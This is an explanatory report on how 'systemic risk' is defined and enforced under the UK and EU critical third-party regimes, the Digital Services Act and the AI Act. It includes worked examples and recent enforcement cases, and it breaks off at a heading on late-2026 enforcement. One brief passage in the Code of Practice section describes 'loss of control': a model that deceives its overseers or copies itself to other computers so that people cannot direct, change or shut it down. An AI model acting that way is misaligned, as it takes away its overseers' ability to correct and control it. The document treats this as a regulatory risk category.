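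The UK started later. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury named five more companies on 17 November.

| List | Companies or groups |
|---|---|
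| EU, November 2025 (19) | Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion (part of Digital Realty), Kyndryl, London Stock Exchange Group's data business, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |
| UK, July 2026 (4) | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Oracle Corporation UK Limited |
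| UK, November 2026 (5) | BlackRock Financial Management, Inc., Bloomberg L.P., Bottomline Technologies Limited, Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited, Form3 UK Limited |

The five groups on both lists are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. The EU list also includes telephone companies, data-centre operators and consultancies that run other companies' computer systems. The November designations added more specialists in finance to the UK list, including Form3, which processes payments for banks.

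The UK list is likely to grow, since the Treasury describes its designations as a rolling programme and the Act sets no maximum, but the government expects the total to stay small. Google Cloud and Microsoft had been under UK oversight for only a few months when they had outages in October and November 2026. The regulators planned to spend a supplier's first year mainly learning about it, so those outages are a weak test of the regime.

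### Two suppliers with the same revenue

Suppose suppliers A and B each earn £40 million a year from financial firms. A sells expense-claims software to 4,000 small brokers and financial advisers, who pay £10,000 each. B carries payment instructions for 40 banks, which pay £1 million each and include most of the country's largest. The table shows how the UK and EU criteria apply to each supplier.

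| Criterion | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the service (UK and EU) | Low, because expense claims can wait | High, because wages and bills go unpaid |
| Number of clients (UK and EU) | 4,000 | 40 |
| Type or importance of clients (UK and EU) | Small firms that few others depend on | Most of the largest banks |
| Clients' total assets (EU) | A small share of the financial system | Most of the banking system |
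| Substitutability (EU law, and the UK regulators' practice) | Eight rivals, and a week to switch | One rival with room for five banks, and nine months to switch |

B would probably be designated in both the UK and the EU, and A in neither, although A has a hundred times as many clients. The supplier's revenue is not a criterion in either test.

Regulators have to read the criteria together, because rivals' limited capacity does not by itself make a supplier systemic. Each of A's 4,000 clients could switch in a week, but if A's rivals can take on only 500 new clients a week between them, the last would wait eight weeks. A is still not a systemic supplier, because brokers can manage that long without expense software. By contrast, if B fails, its rival can take on five banks at most, which leaves 35 unable to send payments that cannot wait even a few days.

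Suppose that B's service runs in a data centre owned by a company, C, that has no financial clients. If C fails, B fails, and the effect on the banks is the same. DORA's criteria expressly include reliance through subcontractors, so EU regulators can take C into account. Section 312L applies to a person who "provides services to" financial firms. The natural reading is that the Treasury could not designate C, so the UK regulators would have to deal with C's weaknesses through B.

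### How the regimes differ

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Services covered | Any service to financial firms | ICT services |
| Can a supplier volunteer? | No | Yes |
| Can the overseer give it orders? | Yes | It can demand information and access, but only recommend changes |
| Financial penalties | None in the Act | Daily payments for withholding information or obstructing an inspection |
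| Last resort | A restriction or ban on the supplier, its clients or both | An order to clients to suspend or end their use of the service |
| Local presence | A UK address for documents | An EU subsidiary within 12 months, if the supplier is from outside the EU |

The UK regulators can order a supplier to change how it runs its service, but the EU's lead overseer can only recommend a change. The EU had better information when it started, because its authorities drew on firms' registers, while the UK regulators relied on occasional data requests and what supervisors already knew. The Treasury chose its first nine suppliers before the regulators had a comparable register, since UK firms will not start reporting their important third-party arrangements regularly until 2027.

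The EU charges critical providers fees that cover the cost of oversight. The UK regulators have yet to decide how to calculate their fees. On 24 November 2026 they asked for views, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for replies.

Because UK and EU authorities both oversee several of the same suppliers, the UK regulators signed a memorandum of understanding with their European counterparts in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) describes the agreement as a way to co-operate more closely in overseeing cloud services and other technology firms, and so reduce the risks from cyber-attacks and outages.

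Regulators can use a memorandum of understanding to share information. Suppliers had told the UK regulators that they worried about having to hand over material they had already given to foreign authorities. The regulators replied that they might ask those authorities for it directly where they had such a memorandum. A memorandum normally has no legal force, though, so it does not allow either side to give orders to a supplier on the other's behalf.

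### Can regulators see the suppliers behind the suppliers?

Soon after the EU published its list, the law firm Morgan Lewis said in *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) that some providers not on it could arguably meet all four criteria. It cited recent worldwide outages, including one on the day of publication, as evidence of how much firms rely on a wider network of suppliers. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who’s Missing?* similarly objected that some disruptive incidents had involved companies missing from the list. These cases show that a firm's direct contracts give an incomplete picture of what it depends on. They do not prove that the companies involved should have been on the list, since the criteria concern whether a provider's failure would seriously affect financial services.

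The authorities reach indirect suppliers through the designated ones. In the UK, a critical third party must manage the risks from its *key nth-party providers*, the companies in its supply chain that are essential to a systemic service. In the example, B would have to find out whether C's data centre has working backup power. Morgan Lewis suggests that the EU could similarly examine critical providers' subcontracting.

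This works if B is designated and knows its own supply chain. It works less well if C serves ten small suppliers that each have ten banks as clients but are not important enough to be designated. No critical third party then has a duty to check C, even though a hundred banks depend on it. The regulators would have to identify C by comparing what the banks report about their suppliers, which is a good reason for the UK to collect these data regularly.

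### Does designation look like approval?

Nine respondents to the consultation worried about a *halo effect*. Financial firms might think a designated supplier was safer than its rivals and move their business to it, which would increase the dependence that concerned regulators.

Designation could increase systemic risk if it led more firms to use the same supplier. In the earlier example, a hundred firms were split between two suppliers, and the chance that all the firms failed in the same year was 0.01 per cent. Suppose the Treasury designates one of the suppliers, oversight halves its chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the fifty firms using the other supplier switch to it. The expected number of firms that fail falls from one a year to half of one, but the chance that all hundred fail rises fiftyfold, to 0.5 per cent.

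UK rules forbid a supplier to suggest that designation means the regulators have approved it or that its services are better, though it may state that it has been designated. The regulators also expect a firm to justify its choice of supplier on grounds other than designation, and they argue that the cost of complying with the rules may cancel out any advantage designation brings. This last argument is weak for the largest cloud providers, which can spread the cost over many customers. Supervisors' questions about a bank's choice of supplier are a better safeguard, because they come when the concentration would grow.

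Four respondents suggested letting any supplier apply for designation, so that rivals could earn the same status. DORA allows this, but the UK Act does not, and the regulators replied that they could not create such a right through their rules. Five others worried instead that the extra costs would put designated suppliers at a disadvantage. The regulators thought designation was unlikely to distort competition much either way, and the designations are too recent to show whether they were right.

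### Suppliers to hospitals, power stations and everyone else

Both regimes cover only finance, so an outage that harmed only hospitals would not meet the test in section 312L. The Treasury says it chose this narrow scope so that suppliers are regulated only for services that could threaten the financial system. The limit is reasonable for financial regulators, who have no expertise in running hospitals, but it leaves other sectors to other laws.

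Even within finance, the UK rules deal better with outages than with bankruptcy. Some respondents wanted suppliers to hold adequate financial resources and prepare for an orderly failure, as banks must. The regulators replied that their rules already require suppliers to consider their finances and plan for how insolvency would affect their services. They also acknowledged that the UK has no special legal procedure for keeping a bankrupt critical third party running, which limits how much preparation they can require.

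The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators in sectors such as energy, transport and health designate critical suppliers. A supplier could qualify if an incident affecting its systems might disrupt an essential service and significantly affect the economy or daily life.

The EU's main cyber-security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include cloud services and data centres. It does not designate suppliers one by one, as DORA does. A smaller company in a listed sector is also covered if disruption of its service "could induce a significant systemic risk", a phrase the directive does not define.

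## How the Digital Services Act uses the term for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 does not define systemic risk either, although much more depends on the term there. The largest social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines must look for systemic risks in their own services every year and reduce the ones they find.

The term took on a new meaning when it moved from financial regulation to the DSA. Financial regulators worry mainly about a bank or supplier that stops working, whereas the DSA is mostly about platforms that work as their owners intend. Recital 79, in the Council of the European Union's text of the act, explains that platforms generally design their services to suit business models that often depend on advertising, and that this can harm society. The DSA also doesn't name the system at risk, whereas the ESRB Regulation names the financial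 system.

### Who has to look for systemic risks

Under Article 33, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines by size alone. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population, and somebody who only views a page counts as a user. A designated company's duties begin four months after the Commission notifies it, and the designation ends if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

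By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. They include Google Maps, Wikipedia and the clothes retailer Zalando as well as social networks. The gaming platform Roblox qualified with an estimated 46.6 million users. A service with 44 million users would have none of these duties, even if harmful posts spread quickly on it.

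The DSA selects companies by scale, and spread matters only for what those companies must then examine. Recital 76 justifies the act's user threshold on the grounds that systemic risks may have "a disproportionate impact" once a service reaches that many people. By comparison, size makes up only a fifth of a bank's score under the Basel Committee's method.

### The four groups of risk

Article 34 requires providers to assess "any systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services, and lists four groups of risks that every assessment must include.

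| Group | Examples in the recitals |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, dangerous or counterfeit goods |
| Fundamental rights | Designs that exploit children's inexperience, false complaints meant to silence a speaker |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | None, since Recital 82 only restates the heading |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | Disinformation campaigns about health, designs that may encourage addiction |

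Providers must consider how five parts of their business affect these risks: the recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next; content moderation; the terms of service and their enforcement; advertising; and the use of data. They must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example through fake accounts, and how illegal content might spread. They assess the severity and probability of each risk, and Recital 79 suggests asking how many people it could affect and whether the harm is reversible.

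Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The provider could change its recommender system, hire more moderators, check users' ages or label faked images, but it must consider how each measure would affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

### One illegal post and a recommender that finds new viewers

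Suppose a celebrity publishes an illegal post, and 5 million followers see it before the platform deletes it that evening. On the same platform, less famous users publish 500 illegal posts a day. The recommender first shows each of these to 1,000 people. Some watch to the end, so the recommender shows the post to others, and every ten views lead to nine more. In the model of cascading failures, *R* is then 0.9, and each post ends up with 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 views.

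| | The celebrity's post | The recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Views in one day | 5 million | 500 × 10,000 = 5 million |
| Views avoided by blocking one post at the start | 5 million | 10,000 |
| Views the next day if nothing changes | Few or none | Another 5 million |
| Daily views if *R* falls to 0.5 | Still 5 million | 1 million |

Both cases are equally large on the first day. The recommender is the clearer case of systemic risk because most of the views come from how the platform works, and moderators will hardly reduce them by removing posts one at a time.

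Recital 80 draws the line slightly differently. It says that illegal content may be a significant systemic risk where it "may spread rapidly and widely", for example through accounts with a particularly wide reach. The celebrity's post fits that description. The most sensible reading is that moderators should handle the post itself, while the risk assessment should cover the ongoing possibility that any popular account could do the same.

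The Digital Services Act requires providers to analyse spread, but doesn't make it a condition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues read Recital 80 as requiring some element of dissemination or amplification, but the recital only gives rapid and wide spread as an example of when a risk may be significant. Article 34 lists "the dissemination of illegal content" and sets no minimum speed or reach.

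The European Commission's preliminary finding against the video app TikTok shows how far the category extends. The Commission reached the finding on 6 November 2026 and announced it in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, pressing the "not interested" button may not be enough to change this. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos.

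The harm in the TikTok case builds up in each user separately rather than passing from one to another, and it is widespread because millions of people use the same feed. In the terms used for finance, this is amplification and a common dependency, without contagion. TikTok can still contest the finding before the Commission decides.

### What the published assessments contain

Companies publish their risk assessments, and the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, reports on them each year with the Commission. Its second report (2026) covers assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines between February 2025 and February 2026, along with audits and evidence from researchers and campaign groups.

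Every provider identified the spread of illegal content as a risk, and nearly all mentioned illegal or unsafe products. Marketplaces described sellers who return under new names after a ban or repost listings with slight changes. Some providers and campaign groups said generative AI makes other risks worse, for instance by producing realistic fake reviews in bulk.

The board also quotes individual companies. Booking.com mentioned ill-intentioned users who might advertise drugs or unlicensed accommodation, and the marketplace Temu mentioned traders outside the EU who might not know EU product rules. In these examples, the companies blame outsiders more than the design of their own services. These are only the extracts that the board selected, but reviewers outside government have also been concerned about how platforms frame risk. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society groups, set four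 benchmarks for the second round of assessments, one of which is whether a platform treats risk as structural or as misuse.

The board's report is more useful as a list of risks than as a measure of them. It covers risks rather than harms that have already happened, and it does not rank its examples. Article 35 requires the board to report best practices, but so far the board has only described what companies do, without judging which measures work. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first report, argues that the board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw more on outside research.

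### The first fines for systemic risk

The Commission has examined some assessments much more critically. Its first DSA fine, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). It did not involve Articles 34 or 35. The next two fines, both against online marketplaces, were about systemic risk.

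In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million after finding that its 2024 risk assessment broke Article 34 by relying on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu. An independent organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also failed to examine whether its recommender and its payments to influencers helped to sell such goods. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision did not reflect its current systems.

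The July 2026 decision fining AliExpress €550 million covered both Article 34 and Article 35. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, it found that AliExpress had breached Article 34 by not realistically comparing the number of its moderators with their workload, overlooking how its recommender and advertising promoted illegal products, and relying on a single measure that did not show whether banned listings came back. It found a breach of Article 35 because illegal listings stayed online for weeks after detection and sellers whom AliExpress had penalised could go on trading. AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate.

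Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said "Scale is not an excuse" in a statement quoted by Corder (2026) in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. But scale is a large part of what made these risks systemic. A million unsafe toys endanger a million children separately, which a financial supervisor might call a large-scale risk. The cases also have a shared source, as systemic risk in finance does, because the same recommender and the same weak checks put many of those toys in front of buyers.

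After a fine, the company must still submit an action plan. The board has a month to give its opinion on the plan before the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission accepted Temu's plan in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised an analysis specific to its own platform and reliable ways to measure whether its changes reduce the risk.

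On 3 December the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Hancock (2026), in *EU: Meta verstößt bei Betrugs-Werbeanzeigen möglicherweise gegen Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission believes millions of these advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and to exchange warning signs with banks and others.

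### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission designated as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so nobody has yet seen how it will assess its systemic risks under the act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the monthly EU audience of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

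The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it can answer with or without searching the web. It is unclear how far the duties cover answers given without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", which Article 34 includes. This seems reasonable, since it would be odd to assess an answer about an election only when the chatbot had searched the web.

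Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's rules on access to data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries in search results, divert readers from news sites.

Recital 80's description of content spreading from account to account fits chatbots poorly. If ChatGPT gave the wrong polling date to one in a thousand of its search users, about 159,000 people would have the wrong date without any of them passing it on. Article 34 would still cover the risk, because it lists negative effects on elections whether or not anything spreads.

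### Is a list enough without a definition?

Hacker and colleagues review critics who argue that an open-ended list lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what systemic risk means. The word "any" in Article 34 implies that there are systemic risks beyond those it lists, but the act gives no test for recognising them. Kaesling and Wolf used harm to sustainability to show how hard it is to tell a systemic risk from a local one. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* observes a strong consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk, yet the act mentions it only in the recitals, not in Article 34.

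The critics also ask which system the act means. It could be the whole platform, its recommender, its advertising or the wider online world. Article 34 identifies where a risk comes from and what it may harm, but does not specify what has to break down. A company that takes the system to be its recommender will look for different problems from one that takes it to be the country's public debate, and neither would clearly be wrong.

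The most serious objection is that a cautious company might suppress lawful posts. Under Recital 84, providers should consider information that is legal but contributes to systemic risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The duty to respect freedom of expression and users' right to appeal against moderation decisions both limit this danger, but companies and officials still have to make difficult judgements. The fines for Temu and AliExpress do not answer the objection, because it is much easier to decide whether a charger is illegal than whether a true but misleading post damages civic discourse.

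The list has been useful because it has let the Commission apply a law from 2022 to a chatbot that became popular later. It also directs attention to design, and in its cases against Temu, AliExpress and TikTok the Commission examined what recommender systems do. Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's approach to the AI Act's definition, partly because the DSA does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced services. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) asked how outside researchers were coping and found that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual, and that they could still supply possible cases.

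This defence is strongest where other laws already define what is harmful, as product-safety law does for toys. It is weakest for elections and civic discourse, where governments disagree about what platforms should do and the recital adds no guidance.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 does not use systemic risk as a legal category. Most services that host users' posts or offer search must assess the risk of illegal content, whatever their size, and the risk of harm to children if children are likely to use them. The largest social platforms have extra duties, and the threshold for these takes account of how content spreads as well as the number of users. A platform must have a recommender system and either more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share each other's posts.

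## What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk, unlike the Digital Services Act. Its definition starts from the source of the danger, which has to be one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, whereas the financial laws start from the system in danger. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

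The act regulates models directly because one model can be built into many products its developer never planned. But its rules for "high-risk" systems apply according to how a system is used, such as for credit scoring. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines.

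### Article 3(65), part by part

The definition is in Article 3(65), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and relies on two others. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

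1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market. This can come from the models' reach, or from harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The first condition causes the most trouble and needs separate treatment.

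In the second condition, the word "or" means that a model with few users can still qualify if it could do serious harm. The harm need not have happened yet, as long as it is reasonably foreseeable.

It is less clear what "Union market" adds. Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading and a broader one, which they prefer. On the narrow reading, the risk must affect trade or business, which would fit the act's legal basis in the EU's power to make rules for the internal market. Large-scale discrimination might then fall outside the definition, because it violates people's dignity without necessarily doing much economic harm. On the broader reading, the Union market is a space that the law creates and regulates, so protecting fundamental rights is part of it.

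The broader reading is probably right, because the definition lists harm to health, rights and society as ways of affecting the market. Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is not conclusive, since it seems to require a separate effect on the market. If the broader reading prevails, the market condition will rarely exclude a serious harm.

The value chain in the third condition runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model ("downstream providers" in the act), to the organisations and people who use those products. A recruitment company might build a tool on a model and sell it to 500 employers. If the model undervalues applicants with foreign names, the same bias could reach all 500. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" diffusion, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses.

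The risk only has to be capable of spreading across the value chain, and the act does not define "at scale". The condition does not easily fit a single criminal who uses a model to help make a weapon, because the harm then reaches people outside the value chain. One could reply that every product built on the model might offer the same help, so the risk would spread through those products.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, the risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use, how the provider releases it and whether somebody could remove its safeguards. An event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city,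 community or field of activity is only one of the recital's many examples, and Article 3(65) does not require a chain reaction.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Hardly any danger is unique to the newest models. Older ones can also write phishing emails, invent facts or give some help to a would-be poisoner. Hacker and colleagues therefore set out three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities:

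- *The category of risk must be specific.* A risk such as help with cyber-attacks would count only if less advanced models did not pose it at all. This would exclude many of the risks that the legislators plainly had in mind.
- *The level of risk must be specific.* A risk counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones, even if the older models pose it to some degree.
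- *The capability need only be present in the most advanced models.* Ordinary abilities such as writing text would be enough, even though older models have them too. Invented facts and large-scale discrimination could then count.

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. An older model and a frontier model each cause 50 deaths a year through wrong medical answers. The older model also adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. The frontier model adds one in 10,000, which is 10 expected deaths a year. The table assumes that both risks meet the other two conditions.

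| Risk | Expected deaths, older model | Expected deaths, frontier model | Systemic if the category must be specific? | Systemic if the level must be specific? | Systemic if the capability need only be present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answers | 50 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| Help with a biological attack | 0.1 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

Hacker and colleagues prefer the most open reading but conclude that the second prevails. The second reading fits the act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, which is a matter of degree. It also fits Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities. Article 51, which sets out how models enter the category, measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation. Measuring them this way would make little sense if they included abilities that almost every model has. The Commission's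 July 2025 guidelines also treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

This seems the best reading of the text, but in the example it leaves out the risk that kills five times as many people. There is a case for leaving it out. If the frontier provider refused to help with biological attacks, most of the extra danger would disappear, because attackers could get little help elsewhere. But if it corrected its medical answers, people using the older model would still get wrong ones. This argument weakens if most patients use the frontier model, since its provider could then prevent most of the deaths.

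Hacker and colleagues also point to a "moving target" problem. A model can lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because better models appear, even though the people using it face the same risks. They give examples of serious harm from models well behind the frontier, such as image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls.

They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to put the heaviest duties on only a few models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating on the most likely sources of harm. But they object that the act presents this choice as part of the meaning of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which models carry the extra duties.

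The act requires frontier companies to assess "systemic risks", so the definition determines which risks they must look for, as well as which companies must do so. On the second reading, the provider of a frontier model could leave wrong medical answers out of that assessment, because older models give wrong answers just as often.

### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51 of the act, a model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

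In practice the first route relies on a count of computer operations. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the model is finished. The accountancy firm EY (2025) notes that the provider can argue in its notification that the model does not present a systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides whether the evidence is good enough. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but not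 until six months after the decision.

Lawyers can disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, they appear to be enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, since otherwise an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would qualify without being dangerous. The provider's right to rebut the presumption supports their reading. But according to Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with such capabilities should count. The two views lead to much the same result if the provider has to prove that its model is an exception.

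For the second route, Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use;
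- its reach in the internal market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. But it measures the effort put into training rather than the model's ability. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a level that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the threshold. A 2023 model that passed the threshold would remain above it even if later models outperformed it.

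According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, 10²⁵ is an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block.

### A model with few users and a model in thousands of products

A rule of thumb for estimating training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Imagine two models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Model A has 400 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Model B has 30 billion parameters, so its training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

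| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.6 times the threshold | About a quarter of the threshold |
| Use in the EU | 50 vetted security companies | 12,000 registered business users, who have built it into thousands of products |
| Presumed high-impact capabilities? | Yes | No |
| Presumed high reach under Annex XIII? | No | Yes |
| Does the provider have to notify? | Yes | Not because of computation |
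| Likely result | In the category unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Outside it unless the Commission designates it |

Having only 50 customers would not help A's provider much, because a model can meet the definition through foreseeable harm instead of reach. A stronger argument would be that A is far behind the leading models despite the computation used to train it. Good safeguards would be a weaker argument, since Recital 110 treats the possibility of removing them as a source of risk.

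In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Mythos, a model rather like A. It restricted access to selected partners because the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous if misused. Although few outsiders could use Mythos, a Commission spokesperson quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once its enforcement powers began.

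Whether the Commission could designate B is less clear, and each side could make a respectable case. Article 51 mentions an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, Annex XIII presumes that B has a high impact on the market, and Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) still requires a risk specific to the most advanced models, and B is not one of them. Although the Annex XIII criteria are broad, Hacker and colleagues regard them as tied to that definition.

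Even if the Commission succeeded, the provider might have little to assess. Suppose B misreads decimal points in invoices and thousands of accounting products repeat the error. Other small models might make the same mistake, and the risk would then not be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though B's popularity is what makes it serious. The act covers B most clearly through the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, which require its provider to tell downstream companies about the model's capabilities and limitations.

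### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
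- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies with the act by following the code or by other means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

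Under that chapter, a provider first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards, limit the release or hold the model back. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. The code's deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

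#### How the code recognises a systemic risk

The code treats the three conditions in Article 3(65) as the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. It then adds six contributing characteristics:

- the risk increases with the model's capabilities;
- it increases with the model's reach;
- it can develop quickly, perhaps faster than anybody can respond;
- it can compound or cascade, setting off other risks or making them worse;
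- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause a disproportionately large effect.

A provider considers these characteristics when deciding whether a risk is systemic, but a risk does not need all six. Help with a biological weapon could qualify because a small group could use it to cause irreversible harm, even if no other system failed as a result. Cascading effects therefore count in favour of calling a risk systemic, but are not required.

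#### The four specified risks

Four risks are on the code's list whatever a provider's own analysis finds:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.* The model could help people cause attacks or accidents, for example by giving a novice knowledge that used to require years of training.
- *Loss of control.* People could become unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself to other computers.
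- *Cyber offence.* The model could help people carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could help somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who make important decisions.

According to Hacker and colleagues, there was considerable tension during the drafting between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention for harms already happening, such as discrimination. They call the result a compromise that favours the first group. The code includes fundamental rights in its general list of risk types but not among the four specified risks. Providers must consider the general list too, so their assessments could still cover discrimination, but they have more freedom to conclude that the risk is not systemic.

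The Commission has since described the duties more broadly. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that providers must address "risks of large-scale harm", and lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the code's four risks. An announcement cannot change the code or the act, but this one suggests that the AI Office would question a provider that ignored fundamental rights. The announcement also explains systemic risk by the size of the harm.

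### Enforcement in late 2026

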